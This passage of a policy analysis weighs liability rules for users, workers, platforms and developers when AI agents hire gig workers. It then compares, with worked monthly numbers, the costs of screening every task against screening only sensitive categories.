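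But harmful requests could then move to the platforms with the weakest checks. GAO quotes the head of a monitoring company, who suggested that the sites that replaced Backpage may have been unable to attract or afford staff who could screen advertisements. Even a small new marketplace for AI agents could matter a great deal. A better rule would require every platform to keep basic records, handle workers' reports and have a contact for the police. Only large platforms would have to run automated screening and review flags around the clock.

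Krook proposes liability for users, workers and developers, but no specific duty for gig platforms. The gap is surprising because the platform holds the posting, the account and often the money.

Krook would make users of AI agents strictly liable for commonly known risks, so a court could hold them responsible without proof of intent or carelessness. One model is Britain's Animals Act 1971, which covers harm done by dangerous animals. The argument for strict liability is that users choose to run an agent, benefit from it and can limit what it may do. It would give them a good reason to issue narrow delegation credentials.

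It would also punish people whose agents had been hijacked, even if they had taken sensible precautions. It would be of little use against a malicious user, who is already guilty of the crime they ordered, and no use against one the police can't identify. Krook also suggests a new offence of deliberately bypassing an agent's safeguards, but acknowledges that this could burden people who bypass them for research.

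Krook makes two different proposals for workers' liability. In the paper's introduction and conclusion, Krook calls for strict liability for commonly known risks, but in the detailed discussion, Krook keeps the existing requirement of knowledge and suggests that courts may develop a duty to take reasonable care. Under such a duty, a worker might be negligent if they accepted a huge transfer of money from an AI agent without asking questions.

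The best argument for strict liability is that it would give workers, who are present when the task happens, a strong reason to ask questions. But a worker could ask sensible questions, be told convincing lies and still be liable. Strict liability could remove the protection that helped the two people acquitted in the Stuttgart parcel case.

Strict liability would also discourage reporting, since a worker who reported a completed errand might be confessing to an offence. If one task in a million serves an attack, someone who does 1,000 tasks a year has about a one in 1,000 chance of doing such a task that year. Many people would reasonably refuse to risk prison for a $25 delivery, leaving the risk to those who most needed the money. A duty of reasonable care is much fairer because workers can comply with it, if platforms give clear examples and pay workers who stop in good faith.

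Developers are better placed to prevent large-scale harm, since one improvement to a model can protect everyone who uses it. Krook proposes strict liability for developers whose agents cause systemic harm, and compares them to chemical manufacturers whose products escape into waterways. A company could also be liable for reckless policies and systems, even if no single employee intended the harm.

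Developers still can't prevent every misuse, and those who release a model for others to run may be unable to monitor it. A developer facing unlimited liability might stop its agents from hiring anyone, which would be another form of de-risking. Small developers would find it hardest to pay for insurance. Holding developers liable only when they fail to take reasonable precautions would preserve much of the incentive to prevent misuse while letting a careful company defend itself.

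### Checking every task or only a few categories

The choice of what to check may affect lawful users more than the choice of who must check it. Take the earlier example platform again, with 10 million lawful tasks a month, and suppose that 2 million requesters post them. The comparison makes these assumptions:

- 100,000 of the tasks, from 50,000 requesters, are in sensitive categories, such as buying regulated chemical products or forwarding laboratory deliveries.
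- A requester must prove their identity before posting any task that the platform checks, and 1% cannot do so.
- A filter run on every task wrongly holds 40,000, including 4,000 in the sensitive categories.
- Each hold lasts four hours, and one held task in 10 expires because the requester needed it sooner.
- Every task pays $25.
- Another 10 tasks serve an attack. Six are in the sensitive categories, and the filter flags 90% of the attack tasks it checks.

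| Monthly result | Check every task | Check sensitive categories only |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful tasks held | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Hours of delay | 160,000 | 16,000 |
| Lawful tasks lost to identity checks | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Lawful tasks lost to delay | 4,000 | 400 |
| Workers' lost pay | $2.6 million | $35,000 |
| Requesters excluded | 20,000, from the whole platform | 500, from sensitive tasks only |
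| Requesters asked for identity documents | 2 million | 50,000 |
| Attack tasks flagged | 9 | 5 |

The lost pay is an upper estimate because some requesters would hire a worker elsewhere. Checking every task would still stop about one lawful task in 100, ten times the limit in the working definition. Checking only the sensitive categories would stop about one in 7,000.

If the platform checked every task, 36,000 of the 40,000 held tasks would be outside the sensitive categories. A theatre company might wait half a day for someone to collect stage props. If it checked only sensitive tasks, the delays would affect customers such as farms, film crews and small laboratories.

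Under the narrow check, these customers would still lose about 1.4% of their sensitive tasks, because the same identity requirement and filter would apply to them. The platform could reduce this burden by keeping a record of customers it had already confirmed. A farm that regularly orders the same supplies would then need another check only if the order, the recipient or the account changed.

The narrow check flags fewer attack tasks, but reviewers could still find as many. If they recognised one in 10 of the nine attack tasks flagged each month under the broad check, they would find about 0.9 a month. To match that under the narrow check, they would need to recognise about one in six. The narrow check produces a tenth as many flags, so the same staff could spend 100 minutes on each instead of 10. That is enough time to call a farm or a laboratory, though nobody has measured how much such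 calls improve detection.

The other four attack tasks would pass unchecked. Workers' reports and police leads could still expose them, and staff should be able to hold any task when they have a specific reason.

The results depend most on the assumption that 1% of requesters can't prove their identity. Without the identity requirement, the broad check would stop only the 4,000 tasks that expired while on hold, or one task in 2,500. That is within the limit, but reviewing the flags would still take about 6,700 staff hours a month. A platform that can afford the reviewers could screen the text of every task and ask for identity documents only in the sensitive categories.
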